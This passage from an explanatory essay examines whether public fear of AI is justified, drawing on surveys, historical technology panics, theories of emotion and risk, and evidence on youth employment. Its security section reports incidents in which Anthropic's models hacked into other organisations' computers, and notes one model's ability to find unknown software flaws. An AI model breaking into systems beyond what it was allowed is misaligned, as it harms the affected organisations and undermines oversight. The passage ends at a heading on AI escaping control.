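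Knowing the arguments doesn't produce agreement either. Roman Yampolskiy and Yann LeCun have both heard the other side's case many times, but Field notes that Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99 percent, while LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, puts it at effectively zero.

Selection can bias the survey results in either direction. People who think AI is dangerous may avoid a career in it, which would make AI researchers look calmer than equally knowledgeable outsiders. Others may enter AI safety because they are worried, which would make safety specialists look more alarmed. Only about 15 percent of the researchers Grace and colleagues contacted took part, and those with strong views on extinction may have been more willing to respond. Samples of the public have similar problems, though Pew reduces them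 by recruiting from randomly selected addresses.

### What Anthropic's staff expect

In August 2026, Anthropic asked 1,334 of its staff and 10,980 US adults many of the same questions. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91 percent of staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of the public. Staff also expected AI to be able to do 75 percent of their own work by then, while US workers expected it to be able to do 28 percent of theirs, according to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*.

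The two groups had similar views of what AI could already do. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un'IA da Nobel entro il 2030* reports that about a quarter of each thought it could design, carry out and publish a scientific study as well as a qualified professional. They disagreed about how fast it would improve. Staff may have been influenced by watching several generations of AI improve up close, which occasional chatbot users would not have seen.

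Among both Anthropic's staff and the public, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong in the two groups. The staff therefore don't seem to have special knowledge suggesting that automation is less of a threat to jobs. If the public came to share the staff's forecasts of what AI will be able to do, it might well become more worried about unemployment.

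Anthropic has an interest in these results because it sells AI and its value depends partly on what people expect AI to do. People who expect rapid progress are also probably more likely to join an AI company, so the answers of Anthropic's staff are a poor guide to what AI researchers in general think.

The surveys also differed in that the public could answer "don't know" and the staff could not, according to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the study. Between 12 and 21 percent of the public did so, depending on the question, and the analysis excluded them. Counting them as people who did not expect a Nobel-level discovery would lower the public's figure from 39 percent to between 31 and 34 percent, so excluding them did not create the gap.

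### Does understanding AI make people less afraid of it?

Studies of AI literacy (knowledge of what AI is and how it works) seem to conflict. In Italy, Russo and colleagues found that people who felt they knew more about how AI works were less anxious about it. But Stephanie Tully, Chiara Longoni and Gil Appel found in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (2025) that people who knew less about AI were usually more willing to use it.

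Tully and colleagues attribute this to a sense that AI is magical. Someone who doesn't know how a chatbot works may be awed that it can write a poem, while someone who knows that it learned from vast amounts of human writing is less impressed. The pattern was clearest for tasks that seem to need human qualities. Differences in how capable, ethical or dangerous people thought AI was did not explain the pattern.

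Both results can be true because learning about AI can make someone less anxious about it and also less willing to use it. Suppose a nervous teacher takes a course on AI. She learns how to write instructions for a chatbot and stops dreading it, so her anxiety score falls. She also learns that it can invent references, so she no longer wants it to prepare her lessons.

The studies also measured knowledge differently. Tully and colleagues tested what people knew, while Russo and colleagues asked people how much they thought they knew. A confident person may both claim more knowledge and feel less anxious. Neither correlation shows what effect teaching the public more about AI would have.

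Experience with AI can also give people new reasons to worry. In the American survey by Anthropic (2026), daily users were less worried about job loss, but worry rose with education. *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (Anthropic, 2026) found that, among users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude, those whose work AI had sped up the most were more concerned about losing their jobs. A programmer who finishes a week's work in a day has reason to think her employer may need fewer programmers.

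Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from surveys of workers. They argue that using AI shows people how much of their own work it could replace, and that people start to expect job losses well before any happen.

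## Which past fears about computers came true

Workers who expect AI to take their jobs share a fear that is more than two centuries old. People who dismiss concern about AI often cite this history, arguing that people have always feared new technology and have usually been wrong, so they are probably wrong about AI too. This argument is about whether fears come true, unlike the general-fear hypothesis, which is about why people worry. Testing it requires looking at what happened after earlier fears.

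### The argument from past panics

*Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle* (Thierer, 2013) defines a "technopanic" as an intense reaction by the public, politicians and academics to a new technology, especially one that young people use. Thierer, a policy researcher, argues that such reactions reinforce themselves. Researchers may find it easier to get grants for studying a problem than for showing that there isn't one, journalists report the most alarming results, and politicians want voters to see them protecting children. Alarm can therefore spread even when the danger is small. It may fade when people get used to the technology or start worrying about something newer.

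The number of radios in the United States rose from 6,000 in 1922 to 44 million in 1940. In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston reported on hundreds of children aged 6 to 16 and concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, the psychologist Orben (2020) points out that many parents today would be delighted if their children put down their phones and listened to a radio play. She describes a cycle in which the public becomes alarmed about a new technology, politicians ask scientists for answers, and the scientists start again from basic questions. A newer technology arrives before they have useful answers, and the cycle restarts.

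In *Why AI Will Save the World*, the venture capitalist Andreessen (2023) argued that every important new technology, including electric light, cars, radio and the internet, has set off a moral panic, and that AI has now set off another. Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024) made the same argument in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*.

Together, these writers support a better argument than "people were wrong before". If alarm follows almost every major technology, we should expect alarm about AI even if AI is safe. And if earlier alarms mostly exaggerated the harm because people adapted in unforeseen ways, someone who knows only that a technology is new and frightening should expect it to turn out fairly well.

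None of them claims that every past fear was false. Andreessen concedes that many technologies have had bad outcomes and says a panic can inflate a legitimate concern. Orben complains that research is too slow to help, and she warns that the past is often too different from the future to predict what a new technology will do. Andreessen also invests in AI start-ups, as Guzman noted in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world’* (2023). That gives him a motive to play down the dangers, but it doesn't make his history wrong.

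### The weavers were right about their wages

The Luddites were English textile workers who destroyed machinery in the 1810s. According to The National Archives, they objected to employers who used new machines to replace skilled workers and push down wages, and they also sent petitions and letters. Many already worked at hand-operated looms or knitting frames, so they can hardly have feared machinery itself. "Luddite" is now used more broadly for anyone who dislikes new technology.

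The attacks began among knitters in Nottinghamshire in 1811 and spread to Yorkshire and Lancashire, where handloom weavers feared the steam-powered loom. The weavers' wages did collapse. The figures below, from Acemoglu and Johnson's *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024), show wages in old pence (240 to the pound).

| | 1806 | 1820 | About 1830 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handloom weaver's weekly wage | 240d | 99d | 75d |
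| Number of handloom weavers | 184,000 | 240,000 | About 240,000 |
| Number of power looms | Very few | 14,150 | At least 100,000 by 1833 |

Weavers told a parliamentary committee that a week's earnings had bought an average of 281 pounds of flour, oatmeal, potatoes or meat around 1800, but only 103 pounds by the early 1820s.

The power loom probably wasn't the only cause of the fall in weavers' wages up to 1820, when there were still about 17 handloom weavers for every power loom. Weaving was easy to learn, and the number of weavers had grown by 30 percent since 1806, so they were also competing with each other. *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* (Allen, 2016) dates the collapse in wages later than Acemoglu and Johnson do, mainly to the 1820s, when power looms were spreading fast. By the middle of that decade, one boy minding two power looms could weave up to 15 times as much as a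 weaver at home, so the Luddites' fear fit the 1820s better than 1812.

Factory owners gained, and so did everyone who bought cheaper cotton clothes. Workers elsewhere gained little at first. Average real wages in Britain probably didn't begin a lasting rise until the 1830s, so a weaver who was 30 in 1812 might not have lived to benefit.

The government ended the revolt by sending 12,000 troops and making it punishable by death to break a knitting frame, according to Knitting Together's *Luddite frame breaking*. By then the Luddites had destroyed more than 800 frames. Occasional attacks continued until 1817.

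Economists of the time also reasoned from past panics, and this misled them. Workers had rioted against spinning machines in 1779, but the machines produced so much cheap yarn that displaced spinners could find work as weavers. Many economists concluded that machinery would do workers in other trades just as little harm. David Ricardo, one of the founders of modern economics, told Parliament in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. Two years later he added a chapter to his main work saying he had changed his mind. Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers' distress was probably the reason, though no record proves it.

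### Computer data banks and privacy

In the mid-1960s, officials in Washington proposed a National Data Center to combine statistical records from different federal agencies. Critics feared that it would become a file on every citizen, which officials could use to control people or punish them for old mistakes. After hostile hearings in Congress, the government dropped the plan. The worry persisted, and Californians surveyed in the early 1970s liked data banks less than any other technology they were asked about.

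Some of what people feared was already happening. In 1970 Christopher Pyle, a former Army intelligence officer, revealed that the Army was keeping files on civilians who had taken part in lawful protests, and that it stored some of the files on computers.

Congress passed the Privacy Act in 1974, a few months after the Watergate scandal forced President Nixon to resign. The act required federal agencies to disclose what record systems they kept, let people see and correct their own files, and limited how agencies could share them. But it had broad exceptions and did not cover private companies, which went on to collect far more personal data than the planners of the National Data Center had imagined.

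Later events confirmed several of the fears. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed that the agency was collecting the phone records of millions of Americans in bulk. In 2015 the government disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check records on about 21.5 million people. The darkest prediction, that data banks would let American officials control the whole population, did not come true. The law may have helped prevent this, but we can't know what would have happened over the past 50 years without it.

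The history of privacy also shows the danger of waiting for proof. Orben cites David Collingridge's argument that by the time a technology's bad effects are obvious, it is so embedded in society that controlling it is slow and expensive. In the 1970s, Congress could have restricted what personal data companies collected before many of them depended on it. This counts against the advice in *Panic Over Generative AI Is Nearing the "Height of Hysteria"* (2023), in which the technology policy institute ITIF urged lawmakers to pause new rules aimed at generative AI until the panic had passed.

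### Screens and miscarriage

Around 1980, several offices in North America reported clusters of miscarriages or birth defects among women who worked at computer screens. Many people suspected radiation or electromagnetic fields from the screens, which worked like the televisions of the time.

Chance alone would have produced some of these clusters. About 15 percent of recognised pregnancies end in miscarriage, so in an office with eight pregnancies, the probability of at least four miscarriages is about 2 percent. Among a thousand such offices, about 21 would have a cluster of that size even if screens were harmless, and those were the offices people heard about.

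The fear that computer screens caused miscarriages was still reasonable enough to investigate. In 1988, researchers at the health care organisation Kaiser Permanente found more miscarriages among women who used screens for over 20 hours a week. But the women reported their screen use after their pregnancies, and those who had miscarried may have remembered it differently.

Teresa Schnorr and colleagues at the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a US government agency, published a better test in 1991. They compared two groups of telephone operators who did similar work, one with computer screens and one without, and used company records to determine how long each woman had worked at a screen. Among 876 pregnancies, the odds of miscarriage were 7% lower for screen users than for the others, though the true difference could plausibly have been anywhere from 37% lower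 to 38% higher. More hours at a screen did not raise the risk.

The study ruled out a large danger from ordinary office screens, but not a small one. It also could not test the effect of one type of field, because both groups were exposed to similar levels of it. A Finnish study in 1992 found more miscarriages among women whose screens gave off unusually strong fields of that type. The fear that computer screens in general cause miscarriages was false, and it largely disappeared after flat screens replaced the old ones.

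### Automation and jobs

In 1964 a group of American academics and activists warned President Johnson that computers and automated machines would soon break the link between work and income, and they wanted the government to guarantee everyone an income. But US unemployment fell from about 5 percent that year to 3.5 percent in 1969. Low unemployment also followed similar warnings in the 2010s, and Andreessen notes that by late 2019 the world had more jobs at higher wages than ever before.

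He explains this with a standard economic argument. Machines let people produce more with less work, so prices fall. Customers then spend the money they save on other things, and the companies that make those things hire workers. Wages also rise, because each worker is more productive.

Acemoglu and Johnson accept that automation can raise wages, but argue that it does not necessarily do so. How much an employer is willing to pay depends on how much one more worker would add to output, which economists call marginal productivity. Automation can raise the average output of the remaining workers while reducing what an extra worker would add. If machines do almost all the work in a factory and a few people look after them, output per person is very high, but the owner has little reason to hire more people or raise wages. Wages are more likely to rise if the technology creates new tasks for people,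 or if other industries grow enough to hire those who lost their jobs. Workers also need enough bargaining power to get a share of the gains.

The losses since the 1960s have mostly fallen on particular groups. The MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative's *What Can the Early Industrial Revolution Teach Us About Technology and Work* reports that automation since 1980 has reduced real wages for the workers it affected. A typist who feared for her job in 1975 may therefore have been right, even though predictions of mass unemployment at the time were wrong.

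The record is also less reassuring about machines that could do every job. Andreessen thinks such machines would make goods almost free and create endless new demand. Ricardo wrote in an 1821 letter that if machinery could do all the work people did, nobody would need human labour. Past automation can't settle the disagreement, because it always left some work that only people could do.

### The year 2000 bug

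Many older programs stored only the last two digits of a year because computer memory was once expensive. In 2000, a program calculating the age of someone born in 1965 might subtract 65 from 00 and get −65. People feared that these errors would cut off electricity, ground planes and shut down banks, and some stockpiled food.

The Y2K bug was real, and it caused problems before 2000. In 1997 a Michigan grocer sued the supplier of its cash registers because they crashed when customers used credit cards that expired in 2000. Companies and governments worldwide spent an estimated $300 billion to $600 billion finding and repairing faulty programs.

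On 1 January 2000, very little went wrong. The United States temporarily lost information from some of its spy satellites. The worst known error emerged months later in Sheffield, England. A hospital computer had miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and given 154 of them wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

Experts still disagree about how much the repairs mattered. Sceptics point out that Italy, Russia and other countries that prepared much less also had few serious failures, which suggests that much of the money may have been wasted. Defenders of the repairs reply that those countries depended less on old computer systems and benefited from software that companies elsewhere had corrected. They add that many small faults could be fixed after they appeared.

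Both sides may be partly right. The satellites and the hospital show that missed faults could do harm, and the repairs almost certainly prevented many more failures in banking and government. But the experience of countries that made fewer repairs suggests a worldwide collapse was unlikely even if others had done the same.

### Counting the outcomes

| Fear | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Power looms would ruin handloom weavers | True | Wages collapsed, though the looms were not the only cause |
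| Data banks would destroy privacy | Partly true | Governments and companies collected and lost vast amounts of data, but total control did not follow |
| Computer screens would cause miscarriages | False | Ordinary screens did not measurably raise the risk |
| Automation would cause mass unemployment | Partly true | Employment held up, but some workers lost their jobs or earned less |
| The year 2000 bug would cause widespread failures | Largely averted | Programmers repaired most of the important faults, though the worst forecasts were probably exaggerated |

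The success rate of these fears is one in five counting only those that simply came true, and four in five counting those that were partly true or averted as well. Anyone who cites this record has to choose how to count, and that choice can affect the conclusion more than the history itself does. Neither figure is a reliable estimate for technology fears in general, because these are five famous cases and not a random sample.

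Averted harms are especially easy to mistake for false alarms. If programmers repair every faulty system in time, New Year's Day looks the same as if the systems had never been faulty, so good repairs make the warning seem foolish afterwards. We can tell the two cases apart by looking for places where nobody acted, or for faults that people found before any damage occurred. The year 2000 bug left both kinds of evidence, but an averted catastrophe that would have affected the whole world at once might leave neither.

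Collections of amusing old panics are also biased towards warnings that proved wrong. Andreessen relies on Pessimists Archive, a project that collects old warnings about technology. In notes on Andreessen's essay, the humanities scholar Alan Jacobs asks whether anyone has ever correctly predicted a bad outcome from a technology and, if so, why those people are not in the archive. A newspaper's warning that novels would corrupt the young suits such collections because its error makes it funny, whereas an early warning about asbestos ends up in a history of medicine. They also leave out harms that too few people feared in time, such as the damage that lead in petrol did to children.

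Even fears that now seem silly can be less foolish than they look. Charles II tried to close England's coffeehouses in 1675 because he thought his critics were spreading sedition in them. Coffee turned out to be fairly safe, but people did meet in coffeehouses to criticise the government. Crashes involving cars, one of the technologies on Andreessen's list, now kill more than a million people a year, though most people think cars are worth having.

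### Which past cases resemble AI?

People often estimate how a new case will turn out by looking at how similar past cases, called a reference class, turned out. This is difficult for AI because it belongs to many reference classes, which lead to different estimates.

| Compare AI with | What they have in common | What the comparison suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee | Both became popular quickly and alarmed some people in authority | The fear will look silly |
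| Personal computers | Both run software and change office work | People will adapt, with losses for some workers and less privacy |
| Nuclear weapons | Scientists who helped develop both warned that they could kill vast numbers of people | The danger is real, and safety depends on what governments do |

Some of these comparisons are better than others. Coffee has almost nothing in common with AI that would affect whether AI is dangerous. Personal computers are much closer, but they don't pursue goals or write their own programs, as AI agents can. Nuclear weapons resemble AI in the scale of the feared harm, but unlike AI, they have no everyday use and are hard to copy. The world has avoided nuclear war since 1945, but the weapons still exist, so nobody can yet say whether that fear will come true.

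Andreessen describes AI as a computer program like any other when he discusses its dangers, but says it may be the most important thing civilisation has ever created when he discusses its benefits. If AI is that exceptional, the history of ordinary technologies is a weaker guide to both its dangers and its benefits.

Every prediction of human extinction so far has been wrong, but nobody would be left to record a correct one. People will therefore only ever see failed predictions in the past, whether their world was safe or they were very lucky. This is no reason to think extinction is likely, but it makes the record much less reassuring than the same record would be for a smaller disaster.

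### How much should false alarms count?

A single false alarm proves almost nothing about AI, because people already knew that some fears are mistaken and others come true. People who worry about AI make the same mistake in reverse when they cite the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who in 1933 dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". His error shows that experts can wrongly call something impossible, but not that any particular danger is real.

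The best reply is that many false alarms in a fair sample should still lower our confidence somewhat. For example, a woman who hears a new alarm might not know how reliable such alarms are. She thinks it equally likely that half of them come true or that only a tenth do, so she first gives this one a 30 percent chance. She then picks four past alarms at random and finds that all were false.

If half of all alarms come true, the probability of four false ones in a row is 0.5⁴, or about 6 percent. If only a tenth come true, it is 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent. She started with the two possibilities equally likely, so she can compare these figures directly:

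P(half come true, given four false alarms) = 0.0625 / (0.0625 + 0.6561) ≈ 0.087

Given the record, her new estimate for the latest alarm is 0.087 × 50% + 0.913 × 10%, or about 13 percent, which is less than half her earlier estimate.

Suppose a friend chose the four cases from a collection containing only false alarms. He would have shown her four false alarms whichever possibility was true, so she has learned nothing about how common false alarms are, and her estimate should stay at 30 percent. If the cases were fairly chosen but she thinks there is only an even chance that they resemble AI closely enough to be relevant, her estimate should fall to about 22 percent.

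Specific evidence about the new danger can outweigh the record of past fears. If that record has led her to an estimate of 13 percent, and she then finds evidence that is three times as likely to exist if the alarm is true as if it is false, her estimate rises to about 32 percent. That is slightly higher than it was before she considered the record.

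## How to tell a sound risk argument from general fear

Specific evidence about AI can outweigh the record of past alarms, but people often dismiss such evidence because of who offers it. They point out that someone who warns about AI has always hated gadgets, or that someone who calls it safe owns shares in an AI company. Both remarks can be true without showing whether AI is dangerous.

### Judging a belief by where it came from

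*Genetic Fallacy* (2018), a chapter in a book on bad arguments, describes the fallacy as judging whether a claim is true solely by its origin. Someone commits it by saying that AI can't threaten jobs because the people who expect job losses are nervous. Those people may still have good evidence for their claim, such as employment statistics.

How a person came to think of a claim is separate from what justifies it. *The Value of Genetic Fallacies* discusses this distinction through the work of the philosopher Hans Reichenbach. The chemist August Kekulé said he got the idea that benzene's carbon atoms form a ring from a daydream about a snake biting its tail. The evidence that confirmed the ring came from later experiments, not from the daydream.

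Origins do sometimes matter. If a friend tells you that a restaurant closes on Mondays and then admits he was guessing, you no longer have a reason to believe him, although the restaurant may still be closed. A debunking argument uses the same reasoning, and it has three premises:

1. A person believes a claim because of some particular cause.
2. That cause would have produced the belief whether or not the claim was true.
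3. The person has no independent reason to believe the claim.

If all three hold, the belief is unjustified. The Critical Thinking Academy's *An Argumentation Scheme for Debunking Arguments* (2025) gives a similar structure, in which the cause of the belief might be evolution, culture or emotion. The philosopher Guy Kahane calls a cause that doesn't track the truth an "off-track process".

*Why the Genetic Fallacy Is Not a Fallacy* (Blog of the APA, 2021) uses Sigmund Freud's account of religion as an example. Freud thought belief in God grew out of repressed guilt over a prehistoric crime. Few scientists take this story seriously, but if it were true, it would count against the belief, because the guilt would produce belief in God whether or not God existed. To debunk a belief this way, a critic therefore has to show both that the causal story is true and that, if true, it would count against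 the belief.

Probability makes the limits of the argument clearer. Suppose a man is equally likely to fear AI whether it is dangerous or safe:

P(he fears AI | AI is dangerous) = P(he fears AI | AI is safe)

His fear is then evidence of neither danger nor safety, so anyone who thought there was a 20 percent chance of disaster before meeting him should still think so afterwards. Debunking his belief removes one apparent reason to worry but doesn't affect the others.

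The argument applies to some people who worry about AI. If a man has refused to use cash machines and mobile phones, and now expects AI to ruin the country but can't say how, his belief is probably unjustified. The argument doesn't apply to a programmer who is just as nervous by temperament but has read reports of AI agents breaking into computers, since those reports are an independent reason to worry. It also doesn't show that the public's worry is unjustified in general, because technophobia and anxious temperament account for only a modest share of the differences in how much people worry about AI.

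Many people can't check the technical arguments and rely on experts instead. If the experts have good reasons for their beliefs, this also gives people a reason for concern that is independent of general anxiety. A debunker would then have to show that something unrelated to the truth caused the experts' beliefs as well.

Dismissals of risk can be examined in the same way. An investor with most of his savings in AI companies has a motive to believe that AI is safe, whether or not it is. An enthusiast may enjoy the technology too much to look for problems. An engineer whose programs have done roughly what she told them to for twenty years may assume out of habit that the next one will too. If these people have no other grounds for confidence, their confidence is as unjustified as the technophobe's dread. If they do have other grounds, such as a study of how AI systems behave, their critics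 have to address that evidence.

### When fear is reasonable

The philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson argue that an emotion is fitting when its object has the quality the emotion presents it as having. According to a review of their book *Rational Sentimentalism* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, a thing is fearsome if it merits fear, not merely if it frightens people.

An emotion can be fitting and still be bad to have. A climber's fear of falling fits the drop below her, even if it makes her hands shake and a fall more likely. D'Arms and Jacobson use the term "moralistic fallacy" for inferring that an emotion doesn't fit because it is wrong to feel it. A similar mistake is common in arguments about AI. Fear of AI may make teenagers miserable or slow useful medical research. Those would be good reasons to try to calm people, but they don't show that there is nothing to fear.

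Fear can also be warranted by the evidence without being fitting, as when a cashier is frightened by a robber's realistic toy gun. Blatter (2025), in *A Paradox of Past-Directed Fear*, describes fear as directed at dangerous things, meaning things likely to cause harm, and examines how warrant and fittingness are related. Nobody yet knows whether fear of advanced AI is fitting, because the systems people fear most don't exist. People can only judge whether the evidence warrants it. How likely harm must be for something to count as dangerous also has to depend on how bad the harm is. A plane with a one in ten chance of crashing is dangerous even though it will probably land.

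In *Moral Emotions as Guide to Acceptable Risk*, the philosopher Roeser argues that emotions help people see whether a risk is morally acceptable. A standard cost-benefit analysis adds up gains and losses but can miss whether the people who bear the losses agreed to them. The Psyche essay *Emotions should be in the heart of complex political debates* applies this argument to energy policy, where compassion can help people notice who suffers from the side effects. It accepts that emotions can mislead and recommends checking them against science and careful reasoning.

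Hayenhjelm (2020), in *Are Moral Emotions Key to Informed Risk Decisions?*, questions whether moral emotions are as central as Roeser thinks. One reason for doubt is that a person may have to notice an injustice before she can be angry about it. Her anger would then result from the insight, not cause it, though it may still make her pay attention.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued against trusting fear in *Probability Neglect* (2002), because people feeling a strong emotion focus on how bad an outcome would be and think too little about how likely it is. After a plane crash, for example, some people refuse to fly even though they accept that the risk is tiny.

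Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, whose work Sunstein draws on, measured this effect by asking people how much they would pay to avoid a painful electric shock or the loss of $20.

| Outcome to avoid | Median payment at a 1% chance | Median payment at a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| A painful electric shock | $7 | $10 |

People roughly matched their payments to the odds when only money was at stake. When they faced a shock, a chance 99 times as high raised their payments by less than half. Human extinction is much more frightening than a shock, so someone alarmed by it may react almost the same way to a 1 percent chance as to a 50 percent chance.

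People who neglect probability can also fear a risk too little. Sunstein says they may treat a risk as zero even when the chance of harm over a lifetime is considerable. In *Worst-Case Scenarios*, he suggests that vivid reminders of past disasters can then be useful, because they prompt people to protect themselves.

Sunstein makes an exception for cases where nobody can assign a probability at all. It may then be sensible to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule called maximin. AI is close to this exception because researchers' estimates of the probability of extinction range from effectively zero to 99 percent. But maximin is less helpful when every option has a terrible worst case. Building advanced AI might end in catastrophe, while refusing to build it might leave the world without a treatment for the next pandemic.

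Roeser and Sunstein are mostly right about different things. A woman who is angry that a company is exposing her to a risk she never agreed to has noticed a real problem with consent. But she needs evidence, beyond her anger, to judge whether the risk is 1 percent or 30 percent.

### Six questions to ask about a warning

A debunking argument fails if there are independent reasons for the belief, so the most useful response to a frightening claim is to look for such reasons. The first five questions below are meant to find them. The last is based on Sunstein's point that frightened people neglect probability.

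| Question | What a good answer shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| How would the harm happen? | Other people can check each step | Whether each step is likely |
| What would count against the claim? | Evidence could, in principle, settle it | Whether anyone has that evidence yet |
| Have its supporters revised it as evidence came in? | They are paying attention to the facts | Whether they revised it correctly |
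| Why AI, and not any machine? | The same argument wouldn't have condemned the bicycle | Whether AI's special features make it dangerous |
| Do informed critics deal with its premises? | Someone has looked for the obvious mistakes | Who is right |
| Is the proposed response proportionate? | Supporters have weighed the odds and the costs | Whether the danger is real |

Some of the answers matter more than others. If nothing could count against a claim, that is a serious flaw, however well the claim does on the other questions. A foolish remedy is less serious, because the warning that comes with it may still be sound. A good argument from an outsider may also have no informed critics simply because no expert has read it.

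One drawback of asking for a mechanism is that a detailed story can seem more probable than a vague one because it is easier to imagine, even though each added step makes it less probable. If a story has five steps, each with an 80 percent chance given the ones before, the chance that all five happen is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. The same disaster could also happen in other ways, so the total risk may be higher.

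The question about other machines is meant to identify arguments that would have applied equally well to radios and railways, and been wrong about them. An argument about AI and wages isn't mistaken just because it would also have applied to power looms, which did ruin handloom weavers.

For an ordinary risk, a precaution is worth taking if:

reduction in probability × size of the harm > cost of the precaution

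A device that cuts the yearly chance of a $300,000 house fire by one in 5,000 is worth up to $60 a year in avoided damage. This kind of calculation becomes unreliable when the harm is human extinction, because a large enough harm can seem to justify any precaution, however slim the chance that it works. Anyone who proposes an expensive precaution against extinction should therefore be able to give evidence that it would lower the risk.

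### Is AI costing young people jobs?

The best-known evidence that AI is reducing young people's employment comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by the Stanford University economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026). They used records from the payroll company ADP, covering between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month, and divided occupations into five equal groups by how much of the work AI could do. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed groups therefore ended about 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others.

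The proposed mechanism is specific. Much of the work junior staff do relies on written, standardised knowledge, and AI is good at such work. Experienced staff rely more on what they have learned in practice. Employers therefore keep the people they have and hire fewer beginners. The payroll data fit this account. The gap comes mainly from reduced hiring, older workers show no comparable gap, and the losses are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks rather than to help with them.

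Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed interest rates for the gap, while others blamed overhiring by technology companies, remote work or the after-effects of the pandemic. Brynjolfsson replied, "Whatever it is, it's not going away." The gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, from 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent in June 2026, and it remains when the researchers leave out technology firms and computing jobs. These findings count against some of the other explanations but don't show that AI caused the gap.

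Three of their own findings point the other way. The gap shrinks when they account for education, though that may be because graduates do much of the work AI can do. Some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and the gap is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records, which overrepresent large firms and exposed occupations. In a summary of the study, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the researchers add that estimates adjusted for each firm's overall hiring now depend more on how they set up the analysis. They no longer lead with those estimates and say that none of their figures measures the effect of AI itself.

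Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* reports that the agency compared hiring rates among people aged 15 to 29 in the six months before ChatGPT's release and the six months before August 2026. The rate fell from 4.0 to 3.3 percent in jobs with little exposure to AI, and from 3.2 to 3.0 percent in jobs where AI could replace people. If AI were the main reason Canadian employers were hiring fewer young people, the rate should have fallen more in jobs where AI could replace them.

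Hiring in coding-heavy jobs fell from 2.5 to 1.9 percent. Tahsin Mehdi, who co-wrote the study, noted that it had risen above 5 percent around 2020 and 2021, so firms may have been correcting for overhiring. He also mentioned American tariffs and changes in immigration, which make it hard to isolate AI's effect in Canada.

The two studies contradict each other less than they seem to. Statistics Canada's age group includes teenagers working in shops and restaurants, whereas the Stanford researchers studied people at the age when professional careers begin. The Canadian data also come from a household survey, and the American gap is smaller in surveys too. The Bank of Canada has found that, since 2019, unemployed people have had more trouble finding work in highly exposed occupations relative to less exposed ones, while rates of losing or leaving jobs have stayed similar in both. That resembles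 the American pattern, but ChatGPT can't have caused any of the change that came before late 2022. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young people in the United States and Britain.

The claim therefore does well on all but one of the questions. It includes a mechanism, evidence could disprove it, its authors have revised it, it depends on something particular to AI, and informed critics have tested it. Whether the response is proportionate depends on what people conclude from the claim. The evidence makes it likely that AI has reduced the number of jobs held by young Americans in exposed occupations, though nobody knows by how much. It doesn't support a forecast of imminent mass unemployment, since total employment in the ADP sample rose by about 6 percent over the same period, and by about 4 percent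 even in the most exposed fifth of occupations. A student might reasonably look for a course with more practical experience, but would be rash to drop out.

### Does AI make it easier to break into computers?

An attacker often needs an unrepaired software flaw to break into a well-protected computer. Finding one used to take a skilled person days or months of reading code. If AI can do this faster and more cheaply, more people can find flaws and more systems become worth attacking. Older scanning programs mainly looked for flaws that someone had already described, whereas AI can look for new ones and write programs to exploit them.

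Anthropic at first withheld its model Claude Mythos from general release because attackers could have misused it. In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that it would have given them previously unknown flaws in almost all the world's software, including every major operating system and browser. Anthropic instead gave it to security firms so that they could repair important programs first. Mowshowitz says he is taking the company's word for much of this, but he notes that Anthropic has publicly identified many of the flaws. Other people can check those by testing whether they let an attacker in.

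AI models have also broken into real systems. In September 2026, Anthropic asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to investigate four incidents in which Anthropic's models had hacked into other organisations' computers, according to The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026). OpenAI had disclosed a similar break-in that summer. These incidents show that AI can exploit flaws in real systems, but they don't show how often criminals succeed with AI.

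The strongest objection to the claim is that defenders can use the same models. A company that uses AI to find and fix flaws in its own code may end up safer than before, and it can check the code before attackers see it. But attackers need only one flaw, and many organisations are slow to install fixes. A hospital running ten-year-old software, for example, is not protected by a fix in the new version.

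There is strong evidence that AI makes it easier to find security flaws, but the claim that it leads to more successful attacks needs separate evidence. Whether computers have become less secure overall depends on how quickly people repair the flaws. A count of newly discovered flaws can't settle this, because it rises when defenders are doing well. The claim that AI has made computers less secure would look weaker if successful break-ins stayed level or fell for several years while AI improved. Precautions such as installing updates promptly and keeping backups are proportionate even if the danger turns out to be modest, because they take little money or effort and also help against human attackers.

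### Could advanced AI escape human control?

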